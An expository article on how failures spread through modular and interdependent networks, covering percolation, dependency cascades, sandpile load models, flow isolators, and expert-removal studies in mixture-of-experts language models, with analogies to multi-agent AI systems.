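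In a hypothetical system of three teams of four agents, every agent can message the rest of its team, and one agent in each team, the lead, also exchanges messages with an orchestrator. If one of these 13 components fails at random, there is a 9 in 13 chance that it is an ordinary team member and all the others stay connected. There is a 3 in 13 chance that it is a lead, which cuts off the rest of its team from the system, and a 1 in 13 chance that it is the orchestrator, which separates all three teams. Links between the leads would keep the teams connected if the orchestrator failed, but they would also let a wrong answer pass directly from one team to another.

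A link through shared memory is easier to overlook than a direct message. Two agents that never message each other can still be linked by a file that one writes and the other reads. A map of messages alone would omit this link and make the system look more divided than it is.

The numerical thresholds don't transfer to teams of this size. Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of 'small' networks*, note that percolation theory is typically exact only for very large networks and derive separate predictions for small ones. Size especially affects the claim that modularity makes no difference under random failure. In an infinite network, even sparse links between modules are so numerous that some survive. But if a single link joins two teams of ten agents and half of all the agents fail at random, the link has about a 76% chance of losing at least one of its ends.

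Percolation theory also measures connection rather than task success, so even an exact prediction would miss an orchestrator that keeps sending work to the wrong team. If the teams can't start without the orchestrator's instructions, its links to them are also dependency links, and its failure stops the teams themselves. Ordinary percolation leaves out this kind of collapse. To find out how losing a particular component affects the work, developers have to remove it, or interfere with its messages, and check the results.

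## Modules that need one another in order to work

In ordinary percolation, a node counts as working while it stays attached to the main body of its network. A dependency link adds the condition that the node at its other end must also be working. Suppose an agent can message five other agents and runs on a language model hosted by one outside service. The agent loses only one contact if another agent fails, but it stops if the hosting service fails, however many contacts it still has.

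Many systems contain both connectivity links and dependency links. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) modelled two networks joined by both. Because of the dependency links, the giant component could drop suddenly as nodes failed, before shrinking gradually to nothing.

### A cascade between two small networks

The standard model comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes, and every node in A has a partner in B. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network.

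Two networks of seven nodes are enough to illustrate the process, with the largest connected piece treated as the giant component. Node A1 is paired with B1, A2 with B2, and so on.

- In network A, node 7 has links to nodes 1, 3, 5 and 6. Node 1 also has a link to node 2, and node 3 has one to node 4.
- In network B, node 7 has links to nodes 1, 2, 4 and 6. Node 2 also has a link to node 3, and node 4 has one to node 5.

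Now A1 fails.

| Round | Stops because it or its partner failed | Stops because it is cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network A) | A1 | A2 |
| 2 (network B) | B1, B2 | B3 |
| 3 (network A) | A3 | A4 |
| 4 (network B) | B4 | B5 |
| 5 (network A) | A5 | none |

Only pairs 6 and 7 survive, so one failure stopped ten of the fourteen nodes. Without the dependency links, it would have stopped only A1 and A2 and left network B untouched. The cascade continues because the two networks have different topologies. A node at the edge of one network can be paired with a node that is the only route to some other node in the second network.

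The usual real-world example is the 2003 blackout in Italy, where power stations needed communication servers for control and the servers needed electricity. A review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), also titled *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, includes a map of a cascade spreading across the Italian networks. The map illustrates how such a blackout could spread, using a run of the model that assigned every server to its nearest power station rather than a record of the actual event.

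### Why the collapse is sudden

In large random networks the model has an exact solution. Let S be the share of all pairs that still work at the end, p the share that survive the initial failure, and k the mean degree of both networks. A pair works if it survived, has at least one link to other working pairs in A, and has at least one in B. Each of the last two conditions holds with probability 1 − e^(−kS), so

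S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The equation for a single network is the same without the square. A single network's percolation threshold is 1/k, where k is the mean degree, while Buldyrev and colleagues found a threshold of 2.4554/k for the coupled pair. With a mean degree of 4, the coupled networks break up when only about 61% of their nodes survive, compared with 25% for a single network.

The square also explains why the coupled networks collapse abruptly. In a single network, halving a very small giant component roughly halves the chance that a node has a link to it. The two sides of the equation shrink together, so the component can become arbitrarily small before it disappears. In the coupled networks, a node needs a link in both A and B, so halving S cuts the chance to about a quarter of its previous value. Suppose the mean degree is 4, 60% of pairs survive the initial failure, and the working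 part has shrunk to 5% of all pairs. The right-hand side of the equation is then only 2%, so the working part keeps shrinking until nothing is left.

As a result, a small difference in the initial damage can determine whether any pairs keep working. At the same mean degree, removing 38% of the nodes leaves 37% of the pairs working in the end, while removing 40% leaves none.

The collapse also takes time. After 40% of the nodes are removed, the giant component of A contains 53% of the original nodes. The next round, in B, reduces this to 43%, and later rounds reduce it to 39%, 36% and 34%. For several rounds after that, the component loses only about 1.5 percentage points per round. Then the loss accelerates again, and the component vanishes in the fifteenth round. Someone who watched only the middle rounds might think the system was stabilizing. Valdez and colleagues point out that a small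 intervention during the slow phase could stop the cascade.

A single network with a few heavily linked hubs normally withstands random failure well, because a random failure rarely hits a hub. Dependence between networks reverses this well-known result. In coupled networks, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links and is easy to cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for a given mean number of links per node, a wider spread in that number made coupled networks more vulnerable.

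### Components that can work without a supplier

Leaving some nodes autonomous, so that they need no partner, can soften the collapse. In the seven-node example, suppose A3 has its own backup supply. When B3 fails in round 2, A3 keeps working and A4 stays connected through it. The cascade stops there, and nine of the fourteen nodes survive instead of four.

Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, worked out the effect for large random networks. They let a share q_A of the nodes in A depend on B, and a share q_B of the nodes in B depend on A. The table gives solutions to their equations for a mean degree of 4 when every node in B depends on A and the initial failures occur in A.

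| Share of A's nodes that depend on B | Surviving share of A's nodes at which B breaks up | B's giant component just before it breaks up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 31% of its nodes |
| 50% | 54% | 17% of its nodes |
| 20% | 45% | shrinks gradually to zero |
| 0% | 40% | shrinks gradually to zero |

The collapse changes from sudden to gradual when q_A falls below about 0.208. So if two networks have the same mean degree and one depends completely on the other, about four-fifths of the other's nodes have to be autonomous to remove the jump. Any reduction in dependence lowers the threshold, even if it is too small to remove the jump. B remains more fragile than a single network even in the last row, because it loses every node whose partner is outside A's giant component.

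Autonomous nodes don't prevent abrupt collapse in every topology. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) coupled two square grids, in which nodes link only to their neighbours. The collapse was abrupt for any share of dependent nodes above zero. The share of nodes that had to survive the initial failure to avoid collapse rose from 59% without dependence to 83% with full dependence. Damage concentrated in one place can be worse. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Recent progress on cascading failures and recovery in interdependent networks*, describe coupled spatial networks in which a hole above a critical radius spreads until it destroys the whole system. The critical radius doesn't grow with the system, so a larger network is no safer against a hole of this size.

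Fewer nodes need protection if the protection is stronger. An autonomous node stops if it loses contact with the giant component, but a reinforced node keeps working and supports every node still connected to it, like an emergency generator that supplies a neighbourhood. According to Li and colleagues, reinforcing 17.56% of the nodes is enough to prevent an abrupt collapse of two fully dependent random networks.

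### Several possible suppliers

A node that depends on others may have more than one possible supplier. Radicchi and Bianconi (2016), in *Redundant interdependencies boost the robustness of multiplex networks*, point out that many real systems consist of several networks, even though each additional network makes a system more fragile if a node needs a working counterpart in every other network. Their model instead requires at least one working counterpart. With two networks, the rules are identical because each node has only one counterpart.

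The next table gives the share of nodes in each network that must survive the initial failure in both versions, for random networks with a mean degree of 4.

| Number of networks | A node needs every counterpart | A node needs any one counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 78% |
| 3 | 92% | 62% |
| 4 | 97% | 55% |

The figure for two networks is higher than Buldyrev's 61% because failures here occur independently in each network. If 78% of the nodes survive in each network, both nodes survive in only 61% of the pairs.

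When a node needs only one working counterpart, the drop at the threshold shrinks from 31% of the nodes to 26% and then 23% as networks are added, but Radicchi and Bianconi found that the transition stays abrupt for any number of networks. Extra suppliers therefore postpone a sudden collapse but don't make it gradual. Like other duplicates, they also help less if they share a cause of failure, as when a team of agents gets evidence by two paths that both lead back to the same faulty document.

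### Modules inside dependent networks

The networks discussed so far had no internal modules. *Resilience of Networks Formed of Interdependent Modular Networks* (Shekhtman, Shai and Havlin, 2015) adds them, using cities as the example. Each city is a module in both the power grid and the communication network. Power stations and communication towers depend on each other only within a city, while connectivity links also run between cities.

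The team removed bridge nodes from one of the networks. With few modules, the cities first separated abruptly and continued to work alone, then collapsed at a second threshold. With many modules, there was only one collapse. For a mean degree of 4, and links 100 times as probable inside a module as between modules, their formula puts the change between these two patterns at about 12 modules, compared with about 38 for a single network. Dependence weakens each module internally, so less damage is needed to break the modules up before they have separated.

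*Cascading failures of interdependent modular scale-free networks with different coupling preferences* (2015) modelled interdependent networks with modules and heavily linked hubs. Adding links between modules made these networks more robust, whether an attack targeted hubs or started inside a module. Matching well-linked nodes with well-linked partners in the same module also made the networks more robust, and kept the cascade of failures mainly in the module where it began.

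This result doesn't hold for every model. *Spreading of localized attacks on spatial multiplex networks with a community structure* (2019) found that links between neighbouring modules could spread local damage instead of stabilizing the system. A review, *Network Properties for Robust Multilayer Infrastructure Systems* (2021), reports that when several networks depend on each other, networks with modules are generally more vulnerable than networks without them. An additional link gives a node another route to the main body of its network, which helps in a model where isolated nodes stop working.

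### Improvements that make a pipeline worse

Trained AI modules can depend on one another in a way that these network models leave out. A module trained on another module's output learns the patterns in that output, including its errors, and may then need those errors to work well.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) describes this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of its examples, a model learns to use a badly calibrated input signal. If someone later corrects the signal without telling the model's developers, the model can suddenly perform worse.

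Suppose a camera module underestimates every distance by 10%, and a planning module has learned to divide by 0.9 to compensate. When an object is 50 metres away, the camera module reports 45 metres and the planner correctly calculates 50. If a developer then fixes the camera module, it reports 50 metres and the planner calculates 55.6. Removing the camera module's error has made the pipeline's final estimate, which used to be accurate, 11% too long.

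Retraining the planner would solve this, but retraining doesn't solve every case. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that improving one module can make the whole system worse, even after the modules downstream have been retrained. They called such changes self-defeating improvements and found them in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images.

A module can improve on average but get worse at the part of its task that the next module depends on. Suppose a booking system relies on speech recognition, and 10 of every 100 words are dates. The old recognizer gets 90 words right, including 9 of the dates. A new one gets 95 right, but only 7 of the dates. The new recognizer is better by the usual measure of overall accuracy, but the booking module now receives the correct date 70% of the time instead of 90%. Retraining the booking module cannot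 reliably restore dates that are missing from its input.

Sculley and colleagues suggested keeping a fixed version of an upstream signal until developers have tested the new one with everything that uses it. But old versions go out of date and take effort to maintain. For today's compound systems, *Optimas* proposes scoring each component with a local measure that tracks the result of the whole system. In the booking example, such a measure would give dates more weight than other words, so the new recognizer would score lower than the old one.

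### How far the models apply to AI modules

Some links in AI systems fit the strict definition of dependency. An agent can't run without its language model, and a program that needs a file in a certain format may stop if it receives something else. Many other inputs are useful but not essential. For example, if the retriever in a retrieval pipeline returns nothing, the generator can still answer from what it learned in training.

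For example, suppose a generator answers 80% of questions correctly with documents and 50% without, and the retriever fails one time in ten. The pipeline would answer 77% of questions correctly, because the generator still gets half of them right when the retriever fails. If the generator could not answer any questions without documents, the pipeline would answer 72% correctly.

The direction of dependence also affects how failures spread. The cascade in the seven-node example happens only if failures can pass back and forth. Most pipelines run one way, so they correspond to the last row of the table on autonomous nodes, where the collapse is gradual. Agents that wait for each other are closer to Buldyrev's model. For example, a writer agent that needs a reviewer's comments to continue and a reviewer agent that needs a draft to start will both stop if either one does.

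As with ordinary percolation, the thresholds don't apply to systems of a few modules. They also assume that a node outside the giant component stops working, but an agent doesn't generally need contact with most of the other agents in its system. Mutual dependence can still turn one failure into many, and backups and alternative suppliers can interrupt the process.

Partial dependence can also hide failures, a problem the network models don't include. When a module stops for lack of input, the failure is obvious and the system can try again, but a generator without its documents still returns an answer, which may look like any other. In the retrieval example, the failures lower accuracy from 80% to 77%. A developer could easily miss that drop on a test of 200 questions, because chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

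## Links that pass on load

One module's failure can cause another to fail even if neither needs the other to work. Suppose two groups of servers independently run copies of the same language model. If one group fails and its requests go to the other, the second group may become overloaded and fail too. But if the second group has enough spare capacity, the link prevents an outage.

### The sandpile model

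Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced a simple model of such cascades in 1987, in which grains of sand represent load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, applied it to pairs of connected networks, with these rules:

- Grains land one at a time on nodes chosen at random.
- A node's capacity equals its number of links. When its load reaches that number, the node topples and sends one grain along each link.
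- The new grains may topple its neighbours, and so on. The next grain lands only when the cascade is over.
- Each grain that moves has a small chance of disappearing, so the network doesn't fill up with sand.

The six-node network of two triangles, ABC and DEF, shows how a link between modules can help or harm. Suppose A and D hold one grain each, C holds two, and the other nodes are empty. A new grain lands on A, which topples and sends one grain each to B and C. C now has three grains and topples, sending one each to A, B and D. D keeps its new grain without toppling, but B topples, and then A topples again. The cascade ends after four topplings, all in the first triangle.

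If D had started with two grains instead of one, the grain from C would have toppled it. D would then have sent a grain back to C, and the cascade would have reached eight topplings, seven of them in the first triangle. So the same link removes load from a module if its neighbour has room, and returns load if it doesn't.

In large networks, a node with k links is about equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to k − 1. An arriving grain therefore topples it with probability 1/k, and a toppling node sends out k grains, so each moving grain sets one more grain moving on average. This is the borderline between cascades that die out quickly and cascades that grow without limit. Most cascades at this borderline are small. In a single network, the probability of a cascade with t topplings is roughly proportional to t^(−3/2), so cascades of at least 100t topplings are only about ten times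 less common than cascades of at least t.

### The best number of links between two networks

Brummitt and colleagues simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links inside its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network. They dropped two million grains and counted a cascade as large if it caused more than 1,000 topplings in a given network.

As p rose from 0.0005 to 0.075, the chance of a large cascade in either network fell by about 70%. The number of links between the networks rose from about one to about 150, compared with 6,000 links inside them. At higher values of p, the chance of a large cascade rose again.

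The initial fall comes from load that leaves the network. Each toppling causes, on average, 1 − p/4 further topplings in its own network and p/4 in the other, or about 0.98 and 0.02 at p = 0.075. The loss compounds, so if none of the load came back, the expected number of topplings per round would fall to 39% of its original value after 50 rounds. The other network usually absorbs the load it receives, because most cascades are small.

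When the team gave some nodes of an isolated network a fourth link, the chance of a large cascade hardly changed. Links help when they connect to nodes that are mostly not part of the same cascade.

The chance rises again for two reasons. With more links between the networks, each can pass more load to the other, and diverted load can return more easily. Each added link also raises the capacity of the nodes at its ends, since a node's capacity equals its number of links. The networks then hold more sand on average, so a large cascade has more to move.

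Real infrastructure often grows in this way, but the assumption that new links add capacity accounts for part of the result. To separate the effect of the links from that of the added capacity, Brummitt and colleagues ran a version in which nodes exchanged an internal link for one to the other network, which kept capacity the same. They compared the largest cascades in the two networks combined at p = 0.005 and p = 0.1. With exchanged links, the sizes of these cascades differed by an insignificant 1.4 topplings. With added links, the cascades at p = 0.1 had about 205 more topplings on average, close to the 190 units of capacity that the links had added.

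The largest combined cascades therefore grew because of the extra capacity, not the connection between the networks. This test doesn't show how much each contributes to the rise in large cascades within one network.

The 0.075 figure is also specific to this setup. In networks of 1,000 nodes, the best p was about 0.12, and it rose to about 0.2 when each node had four internal links instead of three. Brummitt and colleagues expect the optimum to stay above zero however large the networks are. They did not test networks with heavily linked hubs, which are rare in power grids but common in AI systems with a router or orchestrator.

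### What the optimum costs

A value of p that minimizes large cascades in one network does not minimize every kind of cascade. The table gives the best values from the simulations with 2,000 nodes per network.

| Cascades to avoid | Best value of p |
|---|---|
| Up to 51 topplings in one network | 0 |
| 100 to 150 topplings in one network | 0 or 1 (the worst is about 0.05) |
| 400 to 1,500 topplings in one network | about 0.075 |
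| The largest cascades in both networks combined | 0 |

Small cascades become more common with every added link, so someone who judged the links by everyday incidents would conclude that they had made things worse. Brummitt and colleagues compare this to forest fires, where putting out every small fire lets vegetation build up and makes large fires more likely.

The last row shows a conflict between protecting each network and protecting the whole. Two operators who each add links to protect their own network can together make the largest combined cascades worse. *Sandpile Cascades on Interacting Tree-Like Networks*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that sparse links made large cascades less common in each network but made cascades that were large in both more common. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful it would be to lose both networks at once.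 If either can do the other's work, losing both is far worse than losing one, which may be only a nuisance.

When two networks have unequal capacity, the best number of links between them is different for each network. When nodes had three internal links in one network and four in the other, the network with less capacity did best at p ≈ 0.05 and the other at p ≈ 0.3. Theory suggests that cascades from the higher-capacity network to the lower-capacity one are about 25% larger than those in the other direction. Each operator therefore has a reason to add capacity, which Brummitt and colleagues describe as a possible arms race.

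The earlier paper found that if only one network received new load, more links made large cascades in the other network larger and more frequent. That other network has no load of its own to divert, so it presumably benefits little from the links.

The team also tested the model on two real power grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight lines between them. Increasing the number of lines from zero to eight and then sixteen reduced the largest cascades in an individual grid. With sixteen lines, the largest cascades that spread from the neighbouring grid matched the largest that began within the grid only when the neighbour's nodes received about 15 times as much new load as the grid's own. The actual ratio was about 0.7. However, the model simulates sand moving across the grids' topology, which does not follow the laws of electric current.

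In models of interdependent networks, by contrast, more dependence always makes collapse more likely, so dependency links have no such optimum. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that the choice between some links and none may depend on whether overload or lost connection is the greater concern.

### Load in modular small-world networks

In the sandpile model, load spreads to immediate neighbours. In other systems, load is traffic that takes a new route when a component fails. A modular network can reroute traffic poorly because it has few alternative routes.

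In the network of two triangles, nine of the 15 pairs of nodes have one member in each triangle. If every pair exchanges one message, the link from C to D carries all nine messages between the triangles. With a second link from A to F, each link carries 4.5 on average, but if one fails, the other has to carry nine. If its capacity is only six, it fails too, and the network splits. To survive the loss of one link, two equal links each need capacity for twice their normal load, while ten equal links each need only 11% extra.

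In *Cascading failure tolerance of modular small-world networks*, Babaei (2011) simulated cascading failures in modular networks whose components had limited capacity. The modules were small-world networks, in which most links join near neighbours and a few random links act as shortcuts. The links between modules had an important influence on how much of the network stayed connected after a cascade. Babaei also compared several real networks and found that the more modular ones were less robust.

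This fits the sandpile result that adding links between networks helps when there are very few. But real networks differ in many ways besides modularity, and a measure based on the largest connected piece counts the separation of healthy modules as damage. Cui, Gao and Zhao (2007) used a different model in *Cascades in Small-World Modular Networks with CML's Method* and found that the size of disturbance needed to start a cascade also depended closely on modularity.

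### Network isolators

In a power grid or a system of water pipes, a failed link changes the flows elsewhere, and those changes can overload other links. Weak connections between modules reduce this effect but also limit how much power or water the modules can exchange. Kaiser, Latora and Witthaut (2021), in *Network isolators inhibit failure spreading in complex networks*, proved that some patterns of links, which they call network isolators, can eliminate the effect without separating the modules.

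The proof applies to linear flows. Each node has a potential, such as the pressure at a junction of water pipes, and flow runs from higher to lower potential. The flow along a link equals the link's strength times the difference in potential between its ends. Flow into a node equals flow out of it, apart from any fixed supply or demand there.

The strengths of the links between two modules form a matrix, with a row for each node in module 1, a column for each node in module 2, and a zero where there is no link. If this matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, a link failure inside one module does not change any flow inside the other.

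The reason takes only a little algebra. In a rank-one matrix, the strength of the link between node i in module 1 and node j in module 2 is a product u_i × v_j. The total flow into node j from module 1 is then

v_j × U × (m − θ_j)

where U is the sum of all the u_i, θ_j is the potential of node j, and m is the average potential in module 1, weighted by the u_i. Module 1 thus affects module 2 only through the single number m. If a link failure in module 1 raises m by 5, every potential in module 2 also rises by 5. The differences between them stay the same, and so do the flows.

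### A two-by-two example

For example, suppose module 1 consists of two linked nodes, A and B, and module 2 of two linked nodes, C and D. Eight units of flow enter the network at A and leave at C, and all links have a strength of 1. The table shows what happens inside module 2 when the link between A and B fails, depending on which links join the modules.

| Links between the modules | Flow from A to B before it fails | Flow from D to C before | Flow from D to C after |
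|---|---|---|---|
| A–C and B–D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A–D and B–C | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A–C, A–D and B–C | 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| All four | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With only the links A–C and B–D, the failure reduces the flow from D to C by exactly as much as A–B carried. With only A–D and B–C, it increases the flow by exactly as much as A–B carried. With all four links, the two effects cancel. The matrix is then

| | C | D |
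|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 |

The matrix has equal rows, so its rank is one. Without the link from B to D, the last entry is 0 and neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is two and the protection is lost.

In this example, the link from B to D carries nothing while everything works, because B and D have the same potential. An operator could remove it as useless without changing any flow. But if A–B later failed, the flow inside module 2 would rise by a third, which could overload the link from D to C.

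The four links can differ in strength, as long as the strength of A–C times that of B–D equals the strength of A–D times that of B–C (Kaiser and Witthaut, 2020, *Topological theory of resilience and failure spreading in flow networks*). For example, A–C and B–D could have strengths of 1 and 6, and A–D and B–C strengths of 2 and 3.

A single link between two modules also satisfies the rank-one condition, because everything the modules exchange has to cross it. Several links that all meet at one node satisfy it too. These arrangements contain changes in flow perfectly, but the modules depend on one link or one bridge node for their connection. A larger isolator provides containment as well as several routes between modules.

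### Imperfect isolators and real grids

Kaiser and colleagues also measured how well modules contain failures without a perfect isolator. They joined two random networks of 30 nodes through a fifth of the nodes in each, and varied what share of the possible links between those nodes was present. After each link failure, they compared changes in flow in the two modules at the same distance from the failed link. Flow in the undamaged module changed much less when the share of links was very low or very high. When every possible link was present, it didn't change at all.

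Adding links between weakly connected modules can therefore worsen containment before improving it. An operator who stops halfway through building an isolator may end up with less protection than before.

Small errors in a complete isolator do less damage than a missing link. Kaiser and colleagues gradually altered the links of a perfect isolator and found that the effect on the other module grew roughly as a power of the deviation from rank one. In the two-by-two example, if B–D has half the strength of the other links, the failure of A–B changes the flow inside module 2 by 9% of what A–B carried, compared with 33% if B–D is missing.

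A very strong link can also protect modules from each other's failures if it runs along the boundary between them rather than across it. Kaiser and colleagues give the example of a leaf's central vein, which protects each side of the leaf from damage on the other. A strong link keeps the potentials along it nearly equal. When a vein on one side fails, the potentials along the boundary therefore all change by almost the same amount, and flows on the other side barely change.

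The most detailed practical case is the Scandinavian power grid, which has three weakly connected modules. In a simulation of the existing grid, a failure in western Norway started a cascade that spread to other areas. Kaiser and colleagues then added two links, with strengths chosen to create an isolator. When a link on one side failed, the flows inside the module on the other side did not change. They built isolators into models of the British and Central European grids with the same result.

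Kaiser and Witthaut compared the isolator with two other modifications to the Scandinavian grid meant to protect Finland. One strengthened a link along the boundary, and the other added nodes to lengthen the route for diverted power. Both reduced the changes in Finland, but only the isolator removed them completely.

### Where the result stops

For flows of this kind, a network's vulnerability depends more on whether the effects of its links cancel than on how many links it has, so fewer links are not necessarily safer. Removing B–D from the two-by-two network made it more vulnerable, and adding two lines to the Scandinavian grid made the grid less vulnerable.

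However, the theorem covers only the failure of links inside a module while supply and demand stay fixed at every node. If a power station fails and a station in another module has to replace it, the exchange between the modules changes, and no pattern of links can prevent that. Kaiser and colleagues report that the failure of a link within the isolator doesn't in itself make the network more vulnerable, but the two-by-two example shows that the remaining links may no longer protect against the next failure.

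Real electricity flows are only approximately linear. Kaiser and Witthaut note that the approximation usually holds if the grid is not heavily loaded, but one failure is most likely to cause another when the load is heavy. *Targeted suppression of failure spreading in multistable oscillator networks* (Wassmer, Witthaut and Kaiser, 2021) extends the question from linear flows to networks of oscillators that can settle into more than one stable state.

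### Shared queues, compute and quotas in AI systems

None of these studies tested an AI system, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested the sandpile optimum or a network isolator on one. But AI modules often share resources, and simple arithmetic shows that a similar trade-off can arise.

Suppose a language model runs on two pools of five servers. Each server can handle 100 requests a minute and normally receives 85. The servers in a pool share its requests equally, and overloaded servers crash. If one server fails, the other four in its pool each receive about 106 requests a minute and crash too. The table compares three ways of connecting the pools.

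| Connection between the pools | One server fails | Two servers in the same pool fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | One pool goes down | One pool goes down |
| All requests shared equally | Both pools keep working | Both pools go down |
| Each pool can pass on up to 50 requests a minute | Both pools keep working | One pool goes down |

When the pools share everything, nine servers can handle the load at 94 requests each, but eight can't. The limited connection does best here because its limit of 50 requests is more than the 25 a pool needs to pass on after one failure, but less than the 75 the other pool has room for. This is an intermediate amount of connection, as in the sandpile model, although the limit here is on traffic rather than on the number of links.

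The growth in the largest combined cascades in the sandpile model probably doesn't carry over to server pools. Connecting two pools adds no computing power, so it resembles the version in which nodes exchanged links, where those cascades did not grow. Both pools go down in the second row for a different reason. The eight remaining servers share the load equally, so they all exceed their limit at the same time.

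A shared quota can link modules that never exchange a message, so a map of messages would miss this link, as it would a link through shared memory. Suppose ten teams of agents share a limit of 1,000 requests a minute to an outside model, and each team normally makes 80. One team gets stuck in a loop and starts making 400, so total demand rises to 1,120. If the provider refuses the excess regardless of who sent it, every team loses about 11% of its requests. Separate quotas of 100 per team would confine the problem to the team that caused it, but a team that suddenly needed 150 requests could no longer use the others' unused requests.

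Computing load also need not be conserved. A full queue may reject requests, which removes load, but clients may resend them, which adds load and can cause a retry storm. An agent may turn one task into several calls to a model. These differences matter because the sandpile model is exactly on the borderline between growth and decline, with each moving grain setting one more in motion. Over 50 rounds, the expected number of overloads per round would grow more than a hundredfold if each caused 1.1 more on average, but would fall to about half a percent of its original value if each caused 0.9. In such a system, changing how components respond to overload could matter more than changing how many links they have.

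Isolators are harder to transfer because requests don't flow in proportion to a difference in potential. Software decides where they go, for example by sending them to each server in turn. A router in a mixture-of-experts model chooses experts by learned scores and may send one expert more than it can process. A system that always uses the shortest queue is somewhat closer, since work goes where there is less of it, but the flow still isn't proportional to the difference in queue length.

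Copying an isolator could do harm when the links carry messages. If A and B are agents that each send their findings to both C and D, the four links form the same pattern as the perfect isolator in the two-by-two example. But if A sends a wrong figure, C and D both receive it in full. The error isn't divided between them, and a message from B doesn't cancel it.

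## Experts and routers inside a neural network

The network models discussed so far describe AI systems only by analogy, but researchers have tested mixture-of-experts models directly. They have removed experts from trained models, or sent input to the wrong experts, and measured the effect.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its state. The state passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention first brings in information from earlier tokens. A mixture-of-experts layer then does the following:

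1. The router computes a score for each expert from the token's state x.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights g that add up to 1.
3. The router selects the k experts with the largest weights.
4. The selected experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by that expert's weight.

The output of the layer is therefore

y = sum over the k selected experts of [ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x) ]

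where Eᵢ(x) is what expert i returns. The model adds y to the state and passes the result to the next layer.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these into weights of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and with k = 2 the router selects the first two. If the state were the single number 20 and these experts returned 10 and 4, y would be about 7.4 and the new state 27.4. If the first expert failed and returned nothing, the new state would be 20.9, which is wrong, but later layers would still receive everything earlier layers had computed.

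The router and the state link the modules in such a model. The router selects which experts run, and those experts add their outputs to the state, which every later layer takes as input.

### Removing experts one layer at a time

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed experts from OLMoE, a language model with 16 layers and 64 experts in each. Its router selects eight experts per token. At 500 positions in Wikipedia text, they set the outputs of the selected experts to zero, starting with the one with the largest weight, and measured the change in loss.

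Loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A rise of 0.1 nats means this probability fell by about 10%. The table gives the mean rise in nats.

| Layer | One expert removed | Two removed | Seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
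| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers up to layer 9, losing seven of the eight experts lowers the probability of the right token by at most 8%. In layer 15, the last layer, losing a single expert lowers it by about as much, and losing seven lowers it by 35%.

These averages hide large differences between tokens. The median rise in loss after removing seven of a token's eight experts was below 0.02 nats in every tested layer, including the last. But at the worst-affected 5% of positions in layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the right token to 7% of its former value or less.

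Developers who shrink models by deleting experts often rank them by statistics such as how frequently the router selects them or how large their outputs are. Engmann and colleagues tested four such statistics in OLMoE and two other models. At 200 positions per test, they compared the harm from removing the highest-ranked selected expert with the harm from removing the lowest-ranked one. None of the statistics, including selection frequency, reliably predicted which removal would do more harm, although tests of this size could miss small effects. Ranking experts by the router's weight for the particular token did predict this, but only in OLMoE's last layer.

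The experiment removed experts from one layer and at one position at a time. A broken expert would be missing for every token routed to it, and other layers might have lost experts too. If the effects were additive, losing seven experts in each of the five earlier layers in the table would raise the loss by about 0.27 nats, but they may well not be.

### A few experts that the whole model needs

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that some experts, which they call super experts, are nearly indispensable. They removed these experts from four models.

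| Model | Super experts removed | Average score before | After | After random removal instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, different and harder tests. Without its super experts, it solved none of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

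Su and colleagues traced the damage to a few extremely large numbers in the state. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 1 writes an unusually large value into the state of certain tokens, and one expert each in layers 2 and 3 amplifies it. Such values can be up to 100,000 times as large as the others and persist through nearly all later layers. The tokens that carry them act as attention sinks, which receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Attention weights must add up to 1, and a common explanation is that sinks absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. When the team removed the three experts, the large values disappeared and the sinks collapsed.

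Every later layer depends on values that a handful of early experts supply through the shared state, and no other expert supplies the same values.

This is compatible with the redundancy in OLMoE. Three experts chosen at random from 6,144 have only about a 0.15% chance of including a super expert, so tests of random failure will almost never reveal one. Even if the OLMoE experiment had removed a super expert, it could have missed the damage, because it measured the loss only at the token for which experts were missing, and the collapse of a sink harms later tokens. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which both teams studied, the super experts are in layers 3 and 4, but Engmann and colleagues tested layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26.

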